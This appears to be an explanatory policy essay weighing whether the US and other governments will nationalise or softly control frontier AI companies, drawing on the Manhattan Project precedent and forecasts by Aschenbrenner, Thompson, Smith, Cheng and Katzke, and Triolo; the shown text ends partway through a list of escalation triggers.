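# Government Seizure of Advanced AI and What It Would Mean for Global Power

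## What government control of advanced AI can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. As of December 2026, those companies are private, and the leading ones are American. Governments have begun to influence what they build and sell. People use "government control" to describe arrangements as different as a duty to file reports with an agency, a federal shareholding, a state-run laboratory, and the overnight seizure of a company. These arrangements differ greatly in who decides what, and therefore in what they would mean for other countries.

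### Who builds frontier AI, and what there is to control

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index of overall model ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and how far they trail the leading models varies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, partly because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies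 to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a much smaller gap on a single benchmark, where Bloomberg Intelligence found that a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A few points near the top of one test can represent months of work, so Epoch's broader index is probably the better guide. Chinese developers also have fewer resources. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, as Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and Chinese companies still face a large shortage of advanced chips.

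A government that wanted to control one of these companies would care about several assets, which behave very differently:

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They sit in a file, and whoever copies the file has the model.
- Compute means the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. It is bulky and expensive, and nobody can slip it out of a building on a drive. Weights are of little use without it.
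- Staff can resign.
- Research methods live partly in code and partly in the heads of the staff, so some of them leave when people do.
- The decision to train or release a model is a power, and a government can acquire it by letter without touching anything else on this list.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the last of these as the most important: who has custody of a model, who gets access to it, and who makes the final decision on its release. It adds that cloud companies also have a say because they host much of the computing.

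No one can control an open-weight model in this sense, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. A state that seized the developer could not recall the copies. Many Chinese companies release their models this way. By Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones.

### The degrees of control

The list below runs roughly from the lightest hand to the heaviest.

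1. Reporting. The company decides everything and the government merely knows about it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI worked this way. It relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, and it made developers disclose their plans for very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order never obliged them to run any particular test, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

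2. Testing before release. Government experts examine a model before the public gets it, and the company still decides whether to release it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary version lasting 30 days. "Voluntary" may be generous: several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access, according to The Cairo Review.

3. Licensing. The company proposes and the government can refuse. The licence might cover a training run, a release or an export. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) found licensing requirements and threats of export controls already in play that July. A licensing agency can stop a model, but it cannot order one into existence.

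4. Compelled contracts. The government decides what the company must supply to it and whose order comes first, while the company keeps its owners and the rest of its business. The DPA allows this for contracts that national defence requires. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government could use this power to claim so much compute that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Whether that would work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts, is contested.

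5. Equity stakes. The government decides as much as its votes allow. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to Tech Policy Press. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that Washington acquire half of each of the top AI firms, an idea that R Street, a think tank opposed to state stakes of any kind, describes as having an ally in President Trump. A 5% shareholder collects a slice of the profits and has little say. A shareholder with half the votes can block almost anything.

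6. A merged project under state direction. Officials decide what to train, when to stop and who may use the result, and the companies' researchers and chips work for the project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme of this kind on the model of the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether it should happen, sketches how to govern one: a board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. The companies could survive on paper throughout.

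7. Outright ownership. The state holds title to the company and decides whatever an owner decides, down to prices, pay and whether to go on selling to the public at all. It may still hire private managers to run the place.

The order is inconsistent in the middle. A 5% shareholding comes after licensing because it involves ownership, but an agency that can veto a release has far more control over AI than a small shareholder does. Much of the argument about "nationalising AI" confuses ownership with control.

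Nationalisation, strictly, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, so only the last item and perhaps a very large equity stake would qualify. Soft nationalisation is state control over a private company's important decisions without ownership, which a government could gain through licensing, compelled contracts or a merged project. Some writers use "nationalisation" more broadly. Tech Policy Press counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchasing, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. The Cairo Review considers much the same facts and differs mostly in vocabulary, finding soft nationalisation under way and formal seizure a remote option for a crisis.

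### Takeover, seizure and theft

A government might gain control of a company by law or by force of circumstance. In a lawful takeover, the legislature passes a statute or the president uses powers under an existing one. Courts can review the takeover, and owners can claim compensation. This process takes time, so staff can decide whether to stay and foreign rivals can see the takeover coming.

In a crisis, the executive might act first and find a legal argument afterwards. According to The Cairo Review, possible triggers include a catastrophic cyber or biological incident, a major military confrontation, and the discovery that officials had lost sight of what the companies were building. The essay warns that private companies may keep too much autonomy until an emergency forces a "rushed, legally improvised" intervention. Troops or marshals could secure a frontier company's buildings, chips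 and weights in a day, but they could not make its researchers work willingly, and without those researchers even a good model would go out of date.

Theft by a foreign government differs from seizure because the thief copies the model's weights and the developer keeps the original. The thief gets the model as it stood on that day, without the people or computing power needed to produce the next one. That lack would matter less if the stolen model could itself do good AI research.

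The risk of theft is also an argument for state control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

Distillation is similar to theft but milder. A developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, without obtaining that model's weights. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

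### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

How much government control of AI matters depends on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some authors set a higher bar, and Hastings-Woodhouse requires AI to match or exceed people in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

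An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Better models speed up the research, which produces better models, and the gains compound until they are limited by something else, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. A related term, recursive self-improvement, refers to models improving themselves without human help.

The possibility of an intelligence explosion changes how much a lead matters. If progress is steady, a country seven months behind reaches the same point seven months later, and the leader gains little more than a head start. If an intelligence explosion begins during those seven months, the leader might be too far ahead to catch by the time the follower reaches that point. Many of the arguments for a government takeover depend, sometimes implicitly, on the second scenario.

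Officials might not know when recursive self-improvement had begun. The Cairo Review says it may be less than a year away, but does not expect an event like the Trinity test of July 1945, when the first atomic explosion immediately showed that the bomb worked. A government that waits for an equally clear signal could act too late.

### How Washington took over atomic research

Both people who expect a government takeover of advanced AI and people who doubt it often rely on a comparison with the atomic bomb.

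German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Scientists in the United States asked the Army and the Navy for research money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In October 1939 an adviser brought President Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein, who believed that Germany was backing uranium research and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first spending was $6,000 in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). University laboratories did most of the work in those two years, and private foundations paid for most of it.

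American uranium research became secret before it received much money. In June 1940 Roosevelt put it under a new National Defense Research Committee. The committee's head, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, blocked further publication on uranium and kept foreign-born scientists off the committee. A British report of July 1941 prompted a larger effort by estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. In 1942, after Pearl Harbor, the Army Corps of Engineers took over development and construction, with about $54 million of the next year's budget. The scientists' own organisation was left with roughly $30 million for university research and pilot plants. That December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. The investment eventually exceeded $2 billion, and the project employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

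Even so, private companies did a good deal of the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, appealed to the patriotism of managers at DuPont, the chemical company, and persuaded them to build plutonium plants they doubted would succeed in time. Gosling concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", and it would be hard to identify a particular day when the government took over.

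After the war, Washington fought over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and the civilians won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, with just compensation for previous holders. The act banned private ownership of plants that could make enough of it for a bomb. It also revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing the material, again with compensation, and made all data on these subjects secret unless the commission released it. This was outright ownership, although the commission could hire contractors to run its plants. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949.

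Atomic energy had no commercial market in 1946, and Congress wrote in the Atomic Energy Act that the effect of civilian uses "cannot now be determined". The federal government had paid for most of the field it was taking over and was its only important customer. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, raised private money and sell to businesses and the public, so a direct takeover would affect cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products at once.

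In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a government AGI project. He and others who expect one can fairly point out that the state went from $6,000 to a commitment of $500 million in under three years once it feared a rival would get there first. Sceptics can reply that it had no shareholders or paying customers to deal with. That objection is strongest against outright ownership and weaker against licensing or compelled contracts, which leave existing customers in place.

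Three questions follow. Will a national government take control of the most advanced AI, and how fully? Would that control let one country dominate the others? And how would nuclear-armed states react if they thought a rival was about to try?

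## The case that governments will take charge of frontier AI

Predicting that governments will take over AI is different from recommending it, and plenty of people do only one. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, expects nationalisation and is trying to prevent it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, would like public ownership in certain circumstances but does not predict it. The prediction depends on what officials will come to believe and how they will act on it, while the recommendation depends on whether a state would handle AI better than a company.

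### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, from June 2024. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of a 165-page essay, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His account runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves faster than most people notice. By 2025 or 2026 models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, and a year or two later AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work.
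2. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow soon after. Physicists changed their minds about the atomic bomb in much the same way. Leo Szilard saw the possibility early, his colleagues brushed him off, and experimental results then won them over.
3. Something frightens Washington. AI might help novices make biological weapons, or hack critical systems on its own. Or officials might discover that Chinese spies have been inside the American AI companies, which Aschenbrenner thinks fairly likely to be a major factor.
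4. Officials who had paid little attention begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and soon decide that it does.
5. The companies "voluntarily" merge their work into a national effort. The quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's, and his precedent is the set of commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, allied democracies join, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

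Aschenbrenner bases the fourth step, the government's sudden change of mind, mostly on an analogy with Covid. He recalls that in late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the government to respond to AI just as late and clumsily, and then just as dramatically. The slow start of American atomic research fits the same pattern.

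Covid is good evidence that Washington can reverse itself in a month, but weak evidence that it would take over frontier AI. The government sent money to households and businesses, and it bought vaccines from companies that remained private. Hospitals were also filling up, so officials could see the emergency without relying on forecasts. With AI, they might have to act on a warning that experts still dispute, unless an attack or accident settles the dispute first.

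Aschenbrenner thinks AI researchers might end up working for the military, but he considers it more likely that the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government will form a joint venture through defence contracts, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not insist on strict nationalisation, and this merged project under state direction would be soft nationalisation. Civilian uses would return to private companies after the most dangerous period, much as Boeing developed bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He calls his version unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because the United States has never let a company possess a finished nuclear weapon.

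Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the political half of the forecast was behind the technical half. There had been no merger, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, although some of the deadlines run to 2028.

### Why a state might refuse to leave AI alone

In March 2026, two commentators reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let it use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

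Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what would follow if AI really were that important. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argues, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic can either accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson thinks elected leaders should make these decisions, but he says his argument relies only on the observation that states do not tolerate an independent power that could rival their armed forces.

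Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, extends the point to every country. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he writes that a state needs a monopoly on force to make laws or defend anyone. Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. If one company controlled a superintelligence, he argues, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and if several did, their chief executives would be warlords. Smith therefore expects any state, democratic or not, to try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way" once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

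This argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's because it doesn't depend on panic, a timetable or a foreign rival. It would apply to Beijing as much as to Washington. But it doesn't establish that either government would run AI development as a state project.

Part of the case depends on models becoming as powerful as Amodei expects, since Thompson says outright that current ones do not rival the US military. Officials would also have to share that expectation while the government is still more powerful than the companies. If both conditions hold, it is very hard to believe that a government would let a company keep the final say over such a weapon. Thompson and Smith have a strong argument here, because no nuclear-armed state allows a private nuclear arsenal.

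The last inference, from "the state must control this weapon" to "the state must run the organisation that builds it", is weak. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for profit, and the government decides who may buy them without owning the company. Thompson's first option would leave Anthropic with its shareholders, its staff and most of its customers. Smith's "in some way" could include a licensing agency. The argument supports state control over how the most dangerous systems are used, which a government could achieve with fairly limited intervention.

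Smith also sees an economic reason for governments not to restrict AI agents. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, yet governments let the public own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. Locking away AI agents would likewise give up the large economic gains they promise. But Smith suspects that governments have held back mainly because nobody has yet used an AI agent in a terrible attack, and he thinks such an attack is extremely likely. If one came, the obvious response would be to restrict who can use powerful agents, which would stop short of taking over the developers.

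Anyone who predicts a merged project therefore needs a reason to think that contracts, licences and inspections will not be enough. Aschenbrenner gives several as part of his argument that the state should step in.

### What Altman and Karp did and did not predict

In early March 2026, OpenAI was renegotiating the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models. While answering questions on X, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). This is a view about who should be in charge rather than a forecast, and his deference has limits. Altman also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he said it violates the Constitution. That promise comes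 close to the private veto that Thompson thinks no state will accept.

Altman said he had long thought that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he did not know whether it would happen and that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism presented these remarks as an admission that nationalisation is to be expected in the long term, which is a much stronger claim than he made.

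Karp went further. At an investors' summit that same month, he predicted that nationalisation would follow if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military. He warned of a "horseshoe effect" in which left and right agree on nothing except taking over the technology industry (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). By June he had dropped the condition, and said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

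Karp and Aschenbrenner expect the same sort of event for different reasons. Aschenbrenner expects officials to act because AI has become a weapon, while Karp expects politicians to act because voters are angry about their jobs. Karp's scenario could happen with AI no more capable than today's. His worry had some basis. Technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people by early June 2026, and several cited spending on AI, though Karp complained that executives were blaming AI for cuts they had made for other reasons.

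Karp gave no date for his prediction and did not define "nationalized." President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both talking about public shareholdings in AI companies that week, so the word may have meant something well short of seizure. Karp also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Palantir's main AI product relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic, and Gioino points out that Palantir could lose access to one of its best models if Anthropic and the Pentagon permanently cut ties. Karp was also warning those companies to be more accommodating, so if they complied and were not nationalized, he could still claim to have been right.

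Neither man has special knowledge of what officials intend. Their remarks are better evidence that industry leaders now take nationalisation seriously as a possibility, which few did in public when Aschenbrenner wrote.

### The security case for a state project

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that a state project is the only sane option. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* interprets him as both expecting and calling for a Manhattan Project. He gives five reasons.

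One is military importance. He thinks superintelligence could make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. The armed forces would have to replace most of what they own within years and defend against threats such as superhuman hacking and drone swarms capable of a first strike on a nuclear deterrent. In his view, a company developing such a technology is doing defence work even if it is nominally private.

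Another argument concerns the chain of command. Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could decide to take it over. He thinks a chief executive with a private superintelligence might even be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on long-tested checks. Courts, elections, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He adds that the US military could already seize power, yet nobody proposes to check it by giving companies their own nuclear arsenals.

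This argument is a strong reason not to leave superintelligence to one executive's discretion, but a weaker reason to merge the projects. A merger would put every leading model under a single authority, and the old restraints would have to work on a new kind of power. Aschenbrenner recognizes some of this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials who run its AI successor.

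The need to prevent theft is probably the most important argument that governments will take charge of frontier AI. Aschenbrenner believes that private companies cannot protect model weights once stealing them becomes a top priority for Chinese intelligence. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks this argument is sufficient by itself.

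Aschenbrenner also doubts that competing start-ups would make good safety decisions under pressure, or that a regulator could keep up. Suppose tests of a model's trustworthiness look ambiguous, and the developer is considering whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then an intelligence report suggests that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A single project could use some of its lead to be cautious, whereas companies would first have to agree to slow down together.

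The last reason is the need to stabilise world affairs. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to pool their work, as Churchill and Roosevelt did with atomic research under the wartime Quebec Agreement. They would then offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects. Only a government could make or enforce such an offer.

He admits that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he is not confident a state project would handle the safety problems competently, though he thinks the start-ups would be worse. He says the project is inevitable but "whether it's good is not". He would therefore rather the government began a couple of years before the intelligence explosion than in the middle of it. The case is much weaker for readers who doubt that the project is inevitable, because they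 have to weigh a state project of uncertain competence against better security rules for private companies.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, develop the argument from theft in more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers, and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. A former OpenAI researcher thought the executives understood the risk and did not care, since the government would at most punish them lightly. Most of these sources are anonymous, and a joke is weak evidence of an intrusion, so readers cannot verify that every laboratory has "almost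 certainly" been penetrated. The less dramatic claim that start-ups are poor at stopping a determined foreign state is easier to accept.

Harris and Harris also see a problem with a sudden takeover. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect that if the US government launches a national project, it will recognise the need abruptly. But secure data centres take years to build, and much of the equipment inside them comes from China. A government that acted suddenly would inherit the companies' existing buildings and supply chains. Harris and Harris therefore recommend starting the security work now, with or without a full project. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, contract with them or find some other arrangement.

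The most official endorsement came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI more demandingly than most people do, as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

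The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. The commissioners asked for the executive branch to get money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for the secretary of defense to give items the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority ratings for defence orders, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other business. Neither measure would transfer ownership of companies or merge them. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and he described the Manhattan and Apollo projects as contracts with industry too. That description is partly fair, but Manhattan Project contractors such as DuPont worked under an Army general and could not sell the product to anyone else.

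One of the most prominent calls for an AI Manhattan Project came from people who believed AI might be decisive and still wanted private companies to build it. This counts against assuming that if AI is a decisive weapon, it will be built in a state-run laboratory.

Kuiken argued for urgency because Americans should assume they might be surprised at any time by how advanced China is. This is a defensible planning rule, but it would justify a crash programme whatever the intelligence showed. The need for money is not an obvious reason for a state project either. The New Atlantis, drawing on Aschenbrenner's figures, puts the peak annual cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects at 0.4% of GDP each, or about $100 billion today. By early 2025 investors had committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, a single private data-centre venture. A state project would have to offer something that private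 capital cannot buy, such as counterintelligence or the power to make suppliers fill one customer's order first.

### The case for public ownership

Other writers want the government to own AI companies for reasons that would hold if China had no AI industry at all.

In August 2026, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an economic case for nationalization that applies only if investors lose faith in the companies. Their plan is separate from Senator Sanders's proposal for public shareholdings. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. Rival models perform much alike, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. A company in that position could be very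 useful to the public and still be a bad investment, so the two writers propose that the government nationalize it if it collapses.

The proposal would split each company in two. The research and product side would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. The proposal points to the public AI laboratories that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run. Publicly owned models could be open to inspection, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payments, and researchers would move to civil-service pay.

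Schneier and Sanders discuss China only as a source of cheap competition. They regard AGI as a story for investors, and they want public laboratories to drop it as a goal and make AI useful instead. They want the state to step in because AI may not be profitable enough for companies, whereas Aschenbrenner's reason is that it will be too powerful for companies.

Schneier and Sanders's condition had not been met when they wrote. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter in mid-2026, with annualised revenue near $47 billion, while OpenAI's internal projections showed a loss of $14 billion for the year, according to Lichtenberg. Government pay is a more serious problem. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that much of the companies' value lies in their staff, and that researchers unhappy with government salaries can go elsewhere. If Google and Meta were still hiring, the public might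 own models with nobody left to improve them.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and he observes that outsiders cannot tell whether such people are building an extinction machine or using frightening talk to inflate share prices. He thinks either possibility is a reason not to trust the owners. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is uncharitable, since a rule about when to block a release doesn't make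 smaller harms lawful, but it is reasonable to ask why a company should help set the threshold.

His premise that AI is a weapon is close to Smith's, and he shares Aschenbrenner's horror of private command. But distrust of the present owners does not show that the government would be a better owner, and both the left and the right have raised objections. R Street, which favours free markets, argues that bureaucracies protect existing structures, so new firms and ideas would have less chance, and that political favouritism would follow.

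Socialists disagree about nationalising AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that public ownership would change neither aim. Workers who lose their jobs may well agree, unless public ownership also changes what the companies build or who receives the profits.

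Karp's horseshoe could still unite these camps with the security hawks in a vote for state control, but they would have trouble agreeing on how to use it. Aschenbrenner wants researchers in guarded buildings and the weights under military protection, while Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent. A government could not do both, and one that kept the weights secret would be running something much closer to a weapons laboratory than a public utility.

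## The case that governments will stop short of a takeover

Most people who reject Aschenbrenner's forecast still expect Washington to intervene in AI. They expect the companies to stay in private hands, but they disagree about how much control the companies will keep. Some think officials will end up making the important decisions anyway. Others think the government can remain a customer and a regulator, as it is for most of the technologies its armed forces depend on, and they want Congress to limit it to those roles.

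### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Cheng and Katzke (2024) agree with him that advanced AI will affect the balance of power and that Washington will not willingly give up its technological lead. But they expect the government to gain control piece by piece, choosing whatever measures meet its security concerns with the least disruption, and to buy companies outright only as a last resort. They forecast these measures but don't recommend any of them.

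There are three arguments for thinking a merged project unlikely. First, the companies would be expensive to take over. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Taking only the AI divisions would cost less, but shareholders would fight that too, because the parent companies have built their long-term plans around those divisions. Second, American policymakers have mostly believed since the 1980s that private competition produces faster innovation than government management, so they would expect a takeover to endanger the lead it was meant to protect. Third, a takeover may be unnecessary, because officials could get the particular things they want, such as secure model weights or a veto over dangerous uses, without owning the companies.

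The claim that a takeover is unnecessary is the most important of these, because it would hold even if a takeover were cheap and popular. Size and ideology would matter much less to a frightened government. Nvidia's share price would probably not deter a president who believed that superintelligence was a year away. During the Manhattan Project, General Groves had "AAA" priority for critical materials in something close to a command economy, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

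That paper nonetheless predicts a public-private partnership. It describes large nationalisations as "things of the past" and says the US government has had little interest in them or experience with them for decades. It also argues that officials would want willing partners, and that companies are more willing when they can profit.

The point about willing partners still seems right, but the claim about Washington's lack of interest is now much less convincing. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the federal government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and describes them as bids for control with no exit strategy, unlike past bailouts. Owning shares in a company falls far short of running an AI laboratory, but American dislike of state ownership is a weaker reason to rule out a takeover than it was in 2024.

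### The levers, and what moves a government from one to the next

Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of policy levers, most of which range from fairly ordinary regulation to something close to command. Seven of the sets appear below, with some of the precedents Cheng and Katzke cite.

| Lever | Light use | Heavy use | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Officials see new models early | Officials work permanently inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
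| Management | Government advisers join the leadership | Government appoints the executives | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Development | Companies report large training runs | Ban on training above a set size | US moratorium on research that makes pathogens more dangerous |
| Customers | Companies check who their buyers are | A government agency is the sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
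| Compute | Companies register large clusters of chips | Government owns the clusters | Export controls on chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Travel limits or, at the extreme, conscription | Travel restrictions in the Manhattan Project |
| Ownership | Minority stake of 10–25% | Full buyout | The Conrail railway, 1976 |

The remaining levers cover cybersecurity, research secrecy, containment of dangerous models, uses of AI, joint projects with the government, and taxes on profits. A government would combine several of them. It might leave a company's ownership unchanged while vetting its staff, choosing some of its directors, and deciding which foreigners could buy from it.

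Cheng and Katzke use three invented scenarios to show how events could push a government further. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer top researchers tens of millions of dollars a year in cash, and hundreds leave American companies. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, and stations officials in the companies, initially to identify them.

In the second story, American intelligence agencies learn by 2029 that China is close to having drone swarms that can fight without human direction. The news leaks and alarms the public. The US government then requires companies to devote substantial resources to military AI, insists on security clearances and puts its representatives on their boards. It also introduces permits for advanced chips, because export controls have failed to stop smuggling. The permits are the clearest example of how escalation is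 supposed to work, with the government turning to a stronger tool when a weaker one fails.

The government takes over a company only in the 2035 scenario. A biotech start-up's vaccine software turns out to make it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the start-up at its current valuation, hires all its staff and bans similar research elsewhere.

Cheng and Katzke don't claim any of this is likely. But the one full takeover they imagine is of a start-up, the easiest kind of company to buy. This example shows that their theory allows for nationalisation, but it gives little indication of what the same government would do if Google owned the dangerous software.

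The term "soft nationalisation" also covers too much. Most American industries have inspectors, and many sell to the Pentagon, yet nobody would call them nationalised. If a government contract or a reporting rule counts as soft nationalisation, the forecast is almost certain to come true and readers learn very little from it. A more informative forecast would be that officials will gain the final say over what companies train, whom they sell to and when they release a model.

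### Three stages and four triggers

Paul Triolo, an analyst of technology policy in China and the United States, defends something close to that version in his June 2026 essay for The Cairo Review. He expects American control to deepen in three stages:

1. Visibility. Companies must report on their models, large computing clusters and security incidents, and government experts evaluate the models.
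2. Conditional permission. Officials get access to frontier training runs and a say over the riskiest cyber and biological capabilities. Some models are available only to approved users, and there are limits on releasing weights.
3. Operational integration. Companies develop classified versions of their models in secure facilities and come to depend on defence and intelligence contracts. The government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

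At the end of this process the companies would resemble defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. Triolo thinks this suits the American system better than government ownership. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. He expects Beijing also to prefer steering its AI companies to seizing them, though it already has much more control over them.

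The stages describe the depth of government control better than the order in which it arrives. By the time of its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems, while American companies still submitted their models for testing voluntarily. Parts of the third stage were therefore in place before the first was complete.

Triolo names four developments that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond it:

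- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer says that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in ability or a release, or they cannot evaluate it for themselves.
- The armed forces come to rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of an attack, and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company.
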